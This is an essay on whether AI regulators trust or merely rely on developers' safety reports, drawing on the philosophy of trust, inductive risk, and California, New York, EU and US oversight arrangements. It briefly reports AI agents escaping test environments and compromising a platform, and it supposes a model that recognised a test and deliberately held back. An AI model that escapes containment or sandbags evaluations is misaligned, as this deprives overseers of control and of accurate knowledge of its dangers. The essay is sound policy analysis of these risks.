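In *Science Without Trust*, Machery argues roughly as follows that scientists can manage with less than trust:

1. Scientists have to use results that other people produced.
2. To *trust* a source is to be disposed to believe and act on the assumption that the source succeeds in having good reasons for what it asserts.
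3. To *rely* on a source is to be disposed to believe and act on the assumption that it *can* have good reasons for what it asserts and *tries* to.
4. Scientists can use other people's results on the weaker assumption, and are justified in doing so if they have genuine indications of those people's competence and intentions.
5. So science doesn't need trust.

Requiring "good reasons" is a compromise. Machery thinks most scientific assertions would fail if they had to be true or known to count as successful. If the scientist only had to believe an assertion, success would be too easy, because a scientific paper is supposed to do more than report its authors' beliefs.

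Machery illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with baseball. Even the best hitters miss more often than they hit. Ty Cobb's career average was .366, or a little more than one hit in three attempts. A sensible manager wouldn't bet at even odds that his best hitter will get a hit next time, so in Machery's sense he doesn't trust the hitter to get one. He still puts him in the line-up, because he assumes that the hitter is able to hit and will try. This reliance is justified if the manager chose him for his recent batting average, but not if he consulted a horoscope.

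A conversation can work in the same way. Suppose a lost hiker asks for directions, and the person she asks isn't sure but thinks the path on the left is correct. The hiker takes that path but asks again when she meets someone else. Machery says the hiker relied on the first person without trusting them. She believed only that they *might* be right, which was enough for her to act.

Machery uses "trust" and "reliance" differently from most philosophers of trust. His "trust" is close to Holton's reliance, since it means acting on the supposition that a source is right. It includes a disposition to believe the source, which Holton doesn't require, but it doesn't require goodwill, commitment, or anything the source could betray. Machery acknowledges that his distinction differs from Baier's. His "reliance" assumes less than Holton's about whether the source will succeed, but more about its intentions.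 People can rely on a shelf in Holton's sense but not in Machery's, because a shelf doesn't try to do anything.

So Machery's argument shows less than the title of his paper suggests. It shows that scientists can work together without assuming that their colleagues have good reasons for what they report, but not that they can do so without assuming that their colleagues are honest, because relying on colleagues, in his sense, already involves assuming that they are trying to report on the basis of good reasons.

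In Machery's example of fraud, a senior scientist discovered that a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory had made up the exciting data she had been presenting to others. She had stopped reviewing his original data after his first results. Machery says that she should carry on by relying on her collaborators, based on genuine signs of their competence and intentions. That is reasonable advice about her other collaborators, but this researcher wasn't trying to report on the basis of good reasons, so she would have been just as wrong to rely on him as to trust him. She needed to look at his data, which Machery also recommends under the slogan "Rely on, and verify".

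### A source with something to sell

Machery writes about scientists who depend on one another, but his argument could also apply when the source is a company with a product to sell, because he allows that people may try to do well for selfish reasons. A baseball manager can rely on a hitter who only wants a bigger contract. Similarly, a developer may try hard to get its safety tests right because it would lose customers if its model hurt someone.

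A hitter who wants a bigger contract and a manager who wants to win both want the hitter to get a hit. If a gambler bribes the hitter to lose, the manager can't count on the hitter to try, even though he is as skilled as ever. A developer's interests may match the regulator's only in part. The developer has good reason to find out whether its model is dangerous, since it wants to avoid a disaster, but less reason to tell the regulator if the tests go badly, since the regulator may keep the model off the market. So evidence that a developer takes its tests seriously is not, by itself, evidence that it will report the results honestly.

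A hitter's record is also much easier to check than a developer's. Everyone in the stadium can see whether he got a hit, so a manager can look up his average. To compile a similar record for a developer, somebody would have to find out which of its past reports were right. This might be possible for reports about common faults, which soon show up in use. It is nearly impossible for reports about a danger that would appear only if someone tried to build a weapon, because a long period without an attack may only mean that nobody has tried.

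Outsiders can't always see that a source has a commercial stake. In *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, Irzik and Kurtulmus discuss Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study of twelve patients, which suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Wakefield was a doctor at a major teaching hospital and published in *The Lancet*, one of the most respected medical journals, so an ordinary person judging him by his credentials would at first have had good grounds to believe him. But he hadn't told the journal's editor that he was involved in a patent application for a new measles vaccine, or that he had received large sums to look for evidence to support a lawsuit against vaccine manufacturers. Investigators later found that he had manipulated the data.

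By Machery's standard, people who relied on Wakefield in 1998 had plausible signs of his competence and intentions, but the signs of good intentions were misleading. A regulator has the advantage of knowing from the start that the developer wants to sell the model. The regulator shouldn't conclude from this that the developer is lying, but it needs some sign of honest reporting that is hard to fake.

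The batting example is least helpful when a single mistake can do great harm. A baseball team can win with hitters who fail two times in three, and the lost hiker can ask someone else. If a regulator knows only that a report *might* be right, that may justify more testing, but not approving a model that could kill people. Machery can say that scientists should suspend judgement about one another's claims, because they can often keep working while they do. A regulator with a deadline has to approve the model or refuse it, so it needs some idea of how *likely* the report is to be right.

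### How the investigator weighed the two kinds of error

A competent and honest investigator still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Boulicault and Schroeder (2021), in *Public Trust in Science*, trace the problem to work in the 1950s by Richard Rudner and C. West Churchman. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one may be making a mistake, which philosophers call *inductive risk*. Scientists who demand more certainty before accepting hypotheses will accept fewer false ones but reject more true ones. The right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be, so the evidence can't determine it.

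Wilholt (2013), in *Epistemic Trust in Science*, describes a trade-off between how reliable an investigation's positive results are, how reliable its negative results are, and how often it gives a definite answer. A laboratory could avoid nearly all mistakes by calling almost everything inconclusive, but its work would then be of little use. Wilholt concludes that, in the best case, trusting someone as a source of information includes relying on them to have the right attitude toward the possible consequences of their work, which means caring about false positives and false negatives in roughly the right proportions.

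Boulicault and Schroeder give the example of a scientist who reports that an insecticide is killing wild bees. She would consider losing the bees a catastrophe, so she is willing to report this when she is 90% sure. A reader who cares more about harvests might want her to be nearly certain first. He could accept that she is honest and knows far more than he does, and still reasonably decide not to act on her report.

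Wilholt proposes that scientists share conventions, such as a fixed threshold for statistical significance. If everyone follows the same rule, readers don't have to investigate each scientist's values. Boulicault and Schroeder point out that shared conventions also make it harder for researchers to adjust their results to suit a sponsor, because those paid by a tobacco company have to use the same standard as those trying to protect public health.

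But a shared standard may still be the wrong one. Boulicault and Schroeder compare two ways of choosing a standard. The philosopher Stephen John wants scientists to assert in public only what meets a very high standard of certainty, so that almost anyone can accept it. Scientists would then have to keep quiet in public about a substance that was 70% likely to cause cancer. Schroeder wants scientists to use values that come from a fair democratic process, which avoids this problem but takes more work. Schroeder's proposal suits a regulator better, since a legislature can set the standard or authorise the regulator to do it. John's rule would rightly make a developer slow to call a model safe, but it would also make the developer just as slow to call one dangerous.

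Irzik and Kurtulmus extend Wilholt's argument from scientists to the public, and distinguish *basic* from *enhanced* trust in scientists. Basic trust in what scientists tell you is well placed only if they believe it and tell you honestly, and it comes from reliable research. You must also have good reasons to think so, and treat their word as a strong reason to believe it. For enhanced trust, when public welfare is at stake, the scientists must also have weighed the possible errors as you would, and you must have reason to think they did.

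In their example, you are a professor with two honest and competent teaching assistants, and each tells you that they have caught a student cheating in an exam. Your main worry is accusing an innocent student. The first assistant shares this worry, but the second cares more about not letting cheats get away with it. You have basic trust in both, but you would be much more willing to act on the first assistant's report.

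Irzik and Kurtulmus argue that basic trust is more than reliance because it depends on the scientists' honesty and integrity. They are replying to the objection that trust begins only when people share values about error. Wilholt says something similar about scientists. Irzik and Kurtulmus also point out that errors about how stars form are very unlikely to affect anyone's welfare, but it would be odd to say that the public can't trust astronomers. And if the public had a biased view of the risks, perhaps because it ignored harm to some group of people, the objection would imply that scientists who refused to share the bias were untrustworthy.

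These are good replies, and the last one matters for regulators. A developer doesn't become untrustworthy just because it disagrees with the public about risk, since the public may be wrong. But regulators still need to know about the disagreement, because it affects what the developer means when it calls a model safe.

Irzik and Kurtulmus admit that ordinary people will find it hard to check how scientists weighed the errors. They suggest meetings where citizens and scientists spend several days discussing a specific issue, including its inductive risks and whether they agree about them. A regulator can more simply tell the developer in advance how much certainty it requires.

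### What an honest "safe" is worth

This example shows how much depends on honesty and how much on how errors are weighed. Suppose that before any testing, a regulator thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer's tests catch 80% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm for 5% of safe ones.

Imagine 10,000 such models, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The tests catch 800 of these and miss 200. They also raise false alarms for 450 of the 9,000 safe models and clear the other 8,550. Altogether they clear 8,750 models, of which 200 are dangerous. So if the developer always reports honestly, a model it calls safe has a 200/8,750 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.3%.

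Now suppose the developer hides 30% of its bad results and reports those models as safe. This adds 240 dangerous models and 135 safe ones to the group, which now has 440 dangerous models out of 9,125. The probability of danger is about 4.8%, or roughly twice as high. If the developer hides every bad result, it calls all 10,000 models safe, and the probability is still 10%. In general, if the developer hides a fraction *h* of its bad results, the probability of danger after a report of "safe" is

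(0.02 + 0.08*h*) / (0.875 + 0.125*h*).

| Share of bad results the developer hides | Models it calls safe, out of 10,000 | Dangerous models among them | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,750 | 200 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 8,875 | 280 | 3.2% |
| 30% | 9,125 | 440 | 4.8% |
| 60% | 9,500 | 680 | 7.2% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The 30% can also represent the regulator's uncertainty about the developer. For a single report, the probability of danger is the same if the regulator is 70% sure that the developer never hides bad results and 30% sure that it always does. In this calculation, an assurance helps only if it makes hiding less likely. If a signed declaration reduced the chance of hiding from 30% to 10%, the probability of danger would fall from 4.8% to 3.2%.

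The regulator can, however, take seriously a report that the model is *dangerous*, even if the developer hides most of its bad results, because the developer has no obvious motive to make one up. If the developer hides the same proportion of false alarms as of real ones, the probability of danger after such a report is 800/1,250, or 64%, no matter how many others it has hidden.

So far, "safe" has meant only that the tests raised no alarm. But the developer also has to judge whether the model is safe *enough*, which depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose withholding a safe model causes a loss of 5 each for the developer and the public. Releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 10 for the developer, in lost business and fines, but 1,000 for the public.

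Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. The developer does better by releasing it if

10*p* < 5(1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is below one third. For the public, the condition is

1,000*p* < 5(1 − *p*),

so *p* has to be below 5/1,005, or about 0.5%.

After an honest report, *p* is 2.3%, which is far below the developer's limit but more than four times the public's. Releasing the model has an expected loss of about 0.2 for the developer and about 23 for the public, while withholding it has an expected loss of about 4.9 for either. The developer can therefore sincerely write "safe enough", and a regulator that takes its word will approve a model it should have refused. The developer would have been willing to release the model even before any testing, when *p* was 10%.

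A regulator that checks only whether the developer is honest will miss that the developer hasn't weighed the errors as the public would. The developer hasn't lied, and it is trying to assert something for good reasons, so it meets Machery's conditions for reliance. The regulator may even have what Irzik and Kurtulmus call basic trust in it. But like someone who calls leftovers edible without asking who will eat them, the developer has applied its own standard to a risk that other people bear.

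One solution is for the developer to report the probability instead of saying "safe enough", so that the regulator can apply its own limit. Boulicault and Schroeder doubt that this kind of openness is enough for the general public, who would have trouble working through the details. It should work better for a regulator with expert staff, for whom 2.3% is certainly more useful than "safe enough".

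Even so, the 2.3% depends on the developer's earlier decision about how badly a model had to do in the tests to raise an alarm. Suppose a stricter pass mark would have caught 97% of dangerous models but also raised false alarms for 30% of safe ones. A model that passed would then have had about a 0.47% chance of being dangerous, just within the public's limit.

If every alarm keeps a model off the market, the stricter pass mark raises the developer's average loss per model from about 0.4 to 1.4, so the developer has good reason to prefer the lenient one. The public has a much stronger reason to prefer the strict one, which cuts the public's average loss from about 20 to 4.4. That is only slightly better than the loss of 4.5 if no model were ever released.

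The regulator therefore needs to know the model's score, the pass mark, and who chose the pass mark. Mowshowitz raised this issue when he asked what score would have changed Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2. It is best to set the pass mark before anyone has seen the score, because a developer that already knows the result can choose a pass mark that its model will meet.

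## What AI regulators take on developers' word

In the running example, the regulator decides whether a model may go on sale. As of December 2026, California, New York and the European Union don't require developers of the most capable models to wait for such a decision. Developers can release a model the same day they publish its safety report, and officials then decide whether to ask questions, investigate or do nothing. So officials' reliance on a developer shows mostly in what they don't do. An official who reads that a model is below a danger threshold, and therefore spends the week on another company, is relying on the developer in Holton's sense. If nobody at the agency reads the report, the agency isn't relying on it in that sense, although the public may still depend on the report being right.

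### How a claim reaches the state of California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model could do this by, for example, giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

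Suppose such a developer reports that its new model is below the threshold for giving that kind of help. SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses its thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. But the developer decides where the threshold lies and which test to use, and the test is run by its own staff or by someone it picks.

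The developer also writes the transparency report that SB 53 requires it to publish by the time it releases the model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. State officials see the same summary as everyone else. The law doesn't oblige the developer to hand over the test questions or the model's answers, and it gives the state no power to demand a model for testing.

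Under SB 53, the developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law has no routine procedure for showing officials the full version, though the Attorney General could presumably get it in a lawsuit.

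Officials know even less about models that a developer uses only in-house. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The summaries are confidential, which makes sense because they might help an attacker, but it also means no outsider can dispute them. If a developer wrongly reports that a public model is below the threshold, a university researcher might at least find out by testing it.

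Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. The definition is narrow, so a developer that reports none may still have had serious problems. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes how an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurts nobody could still count if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, but that would be harder to establish. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also describes the law's reporting bar as high. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on extending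 the law to more loss-of-control incidents.

From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but CalMatters (2025) points out that the information will be anonymised. The office can use the original reports to track each developer's record, but the public can't.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. When a developer claims that a model is below the threshold,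 it will therefore control every step before publication in New York, as it does in California.

The current text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), is stricter in some other ways. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of the state office that oversees the law. The office can write further reporting rules, so it could perhaps ask for more than summaries.

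In other respects the amendments weakened the law. National Law Review describes an earlier version that banned knowing omissions as well as false statements and protected employees who took their concerns to the Attorney General. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* adds that developers would have had to give state officials access to unredacted safety protocols. The amended Act contains none of these provisions, each of which would have made it easier for the state to find out that a developer was hiding something.

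In November 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state research centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems, saying "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes a possible weakness in the plan, since the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It can choose its own tests for released models but will have to take the developer's word about unreleased ones.

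### Questions that developers have to answer

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. Developers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for such models. In it, the developer describes how it assessed the model's risks and what it did about them.

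Here too, the developer normally chooses the tests and writes the report, though it has less freedom than in California. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This gives the AI Office grounds to object to an easy test. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test those models.

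The AI Office can also check a developer's report for itself. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the powers it gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the developer must give them access. It can order a developer to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that developers can be fined for incorrect, misleading or incomplete answers. So a developer that leaves a bad result out of its answer to the office takes a legal risk, even if everything it says is true.

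The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still didn't have the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

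That last remark describes a problem that neither honesty nor fear of a fine would solve, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is now building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to depend only on what developers tell it.

The Commission has also promised "increased trust" to companies that sign the code. Christoph explains that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail, so in practice the promise is mainly to ask signatories fewer questions. This could be sensible if signatories have already supplied more evidence, but then the Commission has less need to trust them. If it asks fewer questions simply because they signed, it is taking their word.

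### Testing by agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and has updated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release and again afterwards.

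Government evaluators can check the claim about the threshold much better when they run a test and read the answers themselves, because they don't have to take the developer's score on trust. They still depend on the developer to supply the right model. If it sent a weaker version than the one it later released, the evaluators could test it correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Testing the model again after release would help catch this.

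The larger weakness is that the agreements are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the results may be less willing to offer its next model. Similarly, in May 2026, before its powers applied, the European Commission could test only what companies chose to show it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

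The table follows the claim that a model is below the threshold through each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who chose the test | Who ran it | Who summarised it | What officials see | What officials mostly depend on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, released model | The developer | The developer, or people it picked | The developer | A public summary, perhaps with redactions | The developer's word, though outsiders can test the public version |
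| SB 53, model in internal use | The developer | The developer, or people it picked | The developer | A confidential summary | The developer's word |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | The developer, or people it picked | The developer | The same kinds of summary, and anything the office requires by regulation | The developer's word, unless the office asks for more |
| EU code and AI Act | The developer, within limits set by the code | The developer and outside experts | The developer | The model report, and any documents the AI Office demands | Fines and inspection, if the AI Office uses its powers |
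| CAISI agreements | CAISI, for its own evaluation | CAISI | CAISI | The model that the developer supplies | CAISI's own results, and the developer's word that this is the right model |

### Fines, inspections and insiders

A regulator doesn't need to trust a developer if the developer would be foolish to lie. Whether it would be foolish depends on how much it would gain by hiding a bad result, how likely it is to be caught and how much it would then lose. If *B* is the gain, *q* the chance of being caught and *F* the fine, then on money alone hiding pays whenever

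*B* > *qF*.

Suppose a developer could start selling a model a month sooner by hiding a result, and that the extra month is worth 20 million dollars or euros. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation, so a single fine wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which would be enough to deter it if the chance of being caught and fined the full amount was above 3.3%.

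This leaves out, among other things, the damage to the developer's reputation and the possibility of several fines at once. An executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine. Still, a Californian official who accepts a report *because* of SB 53's fines has probably misjudged them.

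Inspections and employees who speak up both raise the chance that a developer is caught. SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect, but it protects insiders fairly well. A developer may not punish an employee who works on the risk of critical incidents for reporting to the Attorney General, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

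But the definition covers employees, so outside specialists a developer hires to grade a model's answers may not be protected. In the EU, both staff and contractors can use an anonymous inbox to write to the AI Office and answer its follow-up questions.

Insiders are most useful for exposing outright lies, because someone at the company usually knows the truth. They are less useful when the test was too easy. California law lets the developer choose the test, so an employee who thinks it was too easy may have no breach to report.

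### What these measures miss

A developer makes no false statement when it accurately summarizes an easy test. Leaving out a danger it never looked for isn't misleading either, provided it doesn't imply that it looked. In California, fines and whistleblowers can do little about these problems, because the developer has broken no rule.

If a developer ran five versions of a test and the model crossed the threshold in one, a summary that mentioned only the other four would probably be misleading, and SB 53 bans materially misleading statements as well as false ones. But regulators could act only if someone found out about the omitted result. They would have the same problem if a developer redacted a bad score as a trade secret. The developer decides what it needs to redact, and an official who reads the published version can't tell whether that decision was fair.

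The ban may also discourage developers from discussing catastrophic risk, because the less they say, the fewer statements they have to defend in court. The duty to publish summaries limits how much they can leave out, but they can still keep the summaries short.

Gaps like these don't force officials to trust the developer, because an official can read a summary, notice how much it leaves to the developer and treat the claim as unproved. An official trusts the developer in something like Hawley's sense only if they accept the claim on this point and would hold the developer to account if it turned out to have cheated.

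### Honest mistakes

SB 53 bans false and misleading statements by developers, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. New York's Act has the same exception. Baier and Jones make trustworthiness depend on motive, and these laws may appear to do the same.

Imagine four developers that each report, falsely, that a model is below the threshold:

- The first used the best test available, and the test missed the danger. The exception protects it.
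- The second sincerely believed its model was safe but skipped half of the test. It was honest but not reasonable, so the exception doesn't apply.
- The third saw a bad score and hid it, so it was neither honest nor reasonable.
- The fourth had a good score, which made its statement look reasonable, but its staff privately knew that the model had recognised the test and held back. It doesn't seem to have acted in good faith, so it is probably not protected either.

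The exception therefore depends partly on whether the developer believed its own statement, but not on why it was honest. A developer that is honest only because it fears the Attorney General can satisfy the exception as easily as one that cares about the public, so the law requires less than Baier or Jones requires for trust.

The two conditions are closer to Moran's requirement that a good assurance come from a sincere and careful speaker. They also match how people blame someone they trusted, since they have no grievance if that person was honest and careful but still failed.

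The exception for honest mistakes doesn't show that the legislators wanted officials to trust developers. Tax authorities also treat honest mistakes more leniently than fraud, and people don't usually take this as a sign that the authorities trust taxpayers. The exception is also practical, because without it developers would have even more reason to say as little as possible.

The good-faith exception could be difficult to apply. Neither law specifies which side has to prove good faith. If the Attorney General has to disprove it, the state will need evidence of what the developer's staff believed at the time, even after it has established that the statement was false. Most of that evidence would be inside the company, so the state would depend on insiders and internal documents.

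### Whether to start with self-reports

The best argument for starting with developers' own reports is that developers know the most. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that reporting helps governments overcome an information deficit. They point out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose frontier models. They also want developers to report "near misses", harms that could have happened but didn't, which an outsider testing the finished model is unlikely to discover.

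Regulators are also short of people. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. New York's new office made its first full-time hire in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although other state staff were already working on the law. Offices this small couldn't repeat every developer's tests, but they can read reports and use them to choose a few models to examine closely.

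A report is useful even to a regulator that doubts it, because it commits the developer to a definite claim. Once the developer states that its model is below the threshold, an employee who saw a score above it can expose the statement as false.

Critics of self-reporting object that developers have a stake in the outcome. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, said "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". This is a strong reason to check favourable reports before accepting them, but a weak reason not to collect reports, since even a biased developer knows things the regulator needs to know.

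A more serious objection is that the same lack of knowledge that makes reports necessary also makes them hard to read critically. An official who has never run safety tests may not notice that an important one is missing. Kolt and colleagues themselves say that the agencies receiving reports need technical competence and independence, and they compare AI with aviation, where regulators can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. Their argument for reporting therefore also supports giving regulators more than reports.

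California's SB 53 gives the state more developer claims to take on trust but little means of verifying them. The law followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which National Law Review summarizes as advocating a "trust but verify" approach. An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the new law left out both the audits and a requirement to disclose testing.

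In November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments. If the legislature adopts them, California officials will no longer have to accept thresholds that developers set for themselves or results that only developers have checked.

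## Whether a company's commitments can ground trust

On Hawley's account, trusting someone means relying on them to keep a commitment, but she doubted that anyone can trust a company. If she was right, a California official can't trust a developer on the basis of its published safety framework, even though the framework lists things the company has said it will do.

Hawley thought that the difference between trust and reliance, which is fairly clear between two people, disappears when one party is an organisation. If she was right, a regulator can rely on a developer but can trust only the people who work there. *Trusting groups* (Bennett 2023) sets out Hawley's reasons and replies to them. Karen Jones (1996) was more permissive. She held that people can trust only things that have wills, but she understood "having a will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. Hawley's arguments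 challenge that broad reading.

### Whether a company chooses its words

Moran's assurance view assumes that speakers freely choose their words. Hawley argued that organisations don't, and that their statements come instead from "the functioning of internal mechanisms". At a developer, these mechanisms would include drafts, legal reviews and sign-offs. If Hawley is right, a safety report is more like a reading from a complicated instrument than like someone's word.

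Bennett replies with the example of a factory that may be polluting a town's water. The residents can test the waste water, study the data that the company sent to the environmental regulator, or believe the company's public statements. The company controls the wording of its statements, so it can use them to mislead people, which it can't do with waste water it never meant anyone to test. This seems right, because a statement edited by several departments is, if anything, more deliberate than most of what people say to each other.

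Bennett also argues that people sometimes need to take an organisation's word. Most readers of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report have neither the time nor the expertise to check the studies it cites. This argument is weaker because those readers could treat the panel's record and procedures as evidence that its reports are accurate, much as Hardwig's layman has reasons to think that an expert has reasons for a belief.

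### Anger at BP

Hawley's other argument concerns feelings such as resentment and gratitude, which Holton and others use to distinguish trust from reliance. Hawley thought that when people seem to resent a group, they really resent some of its members or the wider social arrangements behind it.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which BP's negligence killed 11 workers, many people were angry at BP itself. This seems to be a counterexample to Hawley's view, but Bennett gives two reasons to side with Hawley. Some philosophers think that people who resent wrongdoers demand that they feel the pain they caused, and a corporation can't feel anything. Resentment is also usually a response to a personal slight, but BP's negligence may have come from incompetence or cost-cutting that had nothing to do with its victims.

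Others disagree. Björnsson and Hess, whom Bennett cites, argue that a corporation can have something that works like guilt without feeling anything. Pouryousefi and Tallant point to data suggesting that people in Britain are often angry at banks, not only at bankers. The data are good evidence of what people feel, but Hawley could accept them and still say the anger is misdirected.

Bennett's main reply is that trust in groups doesn't depend on resentment. A corrupt politician may rely on the courts being too dysfunctional to catch him, but it would be odd to say that he trusts them. Someone who dislikes profit-driven drug companies may rely on them to develop a Covid vaccine quickly without trusting them. So trusting a group differs from relying on it, even if nobody can sensibly resent a group.

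### What a company needs in order to be trusted

Bennett explains that difference by adding a condition about motive to Hawley's account. Suppose a friend promises to meet you at the pub and forgets her promise to you, but turns up because she made the same promise to someone else in the group. You could have relied on her to be there, but her arrival is no sign that she is trustworthy. Bennett concludes that trusting someone to do something means being confident that a commitment will *motivate* them to do it.

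To qualify for trust, an organisation would need to be able to make commitments, carry them out, and respond to reasons that other people give it. Bennett argues that many organisations can do all three. A company takes on commitments when it signs a contract or runs a factory under pollution rules, and people generally expect it to understand those rules and act on them. Members of a trade union can persuade the union to change its strategy. An AI developer similarly publishes a framework, assigns staff to run the tests, and may change its plans when a regulator points out a mistake.

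Trusting a company is different from trusting particular people in it. People can remain confident in an institution when its staff change, or when they know nothing about the staff. They can also trust the staff and doubt the institution. An official might think highly of every engineer on a developer's testing team but suspect that their managers never pass on bad results.

Bennett's condition about motive is harder to apply to a company than to a friend. Suppose a developer reports a bad test result. The engineer insisted on it out of conscience, the lawyers agreed because they feared a fine, and the chief executive thought that customers would value the candour. It isn't obvious which of these was the company's motive. Perhaps the best an outsider can do is look at how the company makes decisions. If its release procedure requires the tests in the framework, and managers can't waive them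 when a launch is late, then the commitment itself is plausibly part of the company's motive. Hawley's simpler account ignores motive, so an outsider needs to know less to apply it, and on that account a developer can clearly have commitments and keep or break them.

### Whether an agency can be betrayed

The same question arises about the regulator. An agency can't feel betrayed, just as BP can't feel guilty, so it may seem that only the agency's staff can be betrayed.

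Suppose an official accepts a developer's assurance in March and retires in June. In September her successor discovers that the developer hid its worst results. The retired official may feel deceived, but the successor never believed the developer. The developer still owes the successor an explanation, because the official accepted the assurance on the agency's behalf. So if the test for trust is whether the source would owe someone an explanation, an agency can be let down in its own right. The agency can also trust in Bennett's sense, since it can plan on a commitment and stop relying on a company that breaks one.

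A developer's false report deceives the agency, but it mostly endangers members of the public, many of whom have never heard of the developer and so can hardly have trusted it. Similarly, if an accountant lies to a child's guardian about an inheritance, it is the child who loses the money.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of control at each company:

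1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in relation to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking.
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

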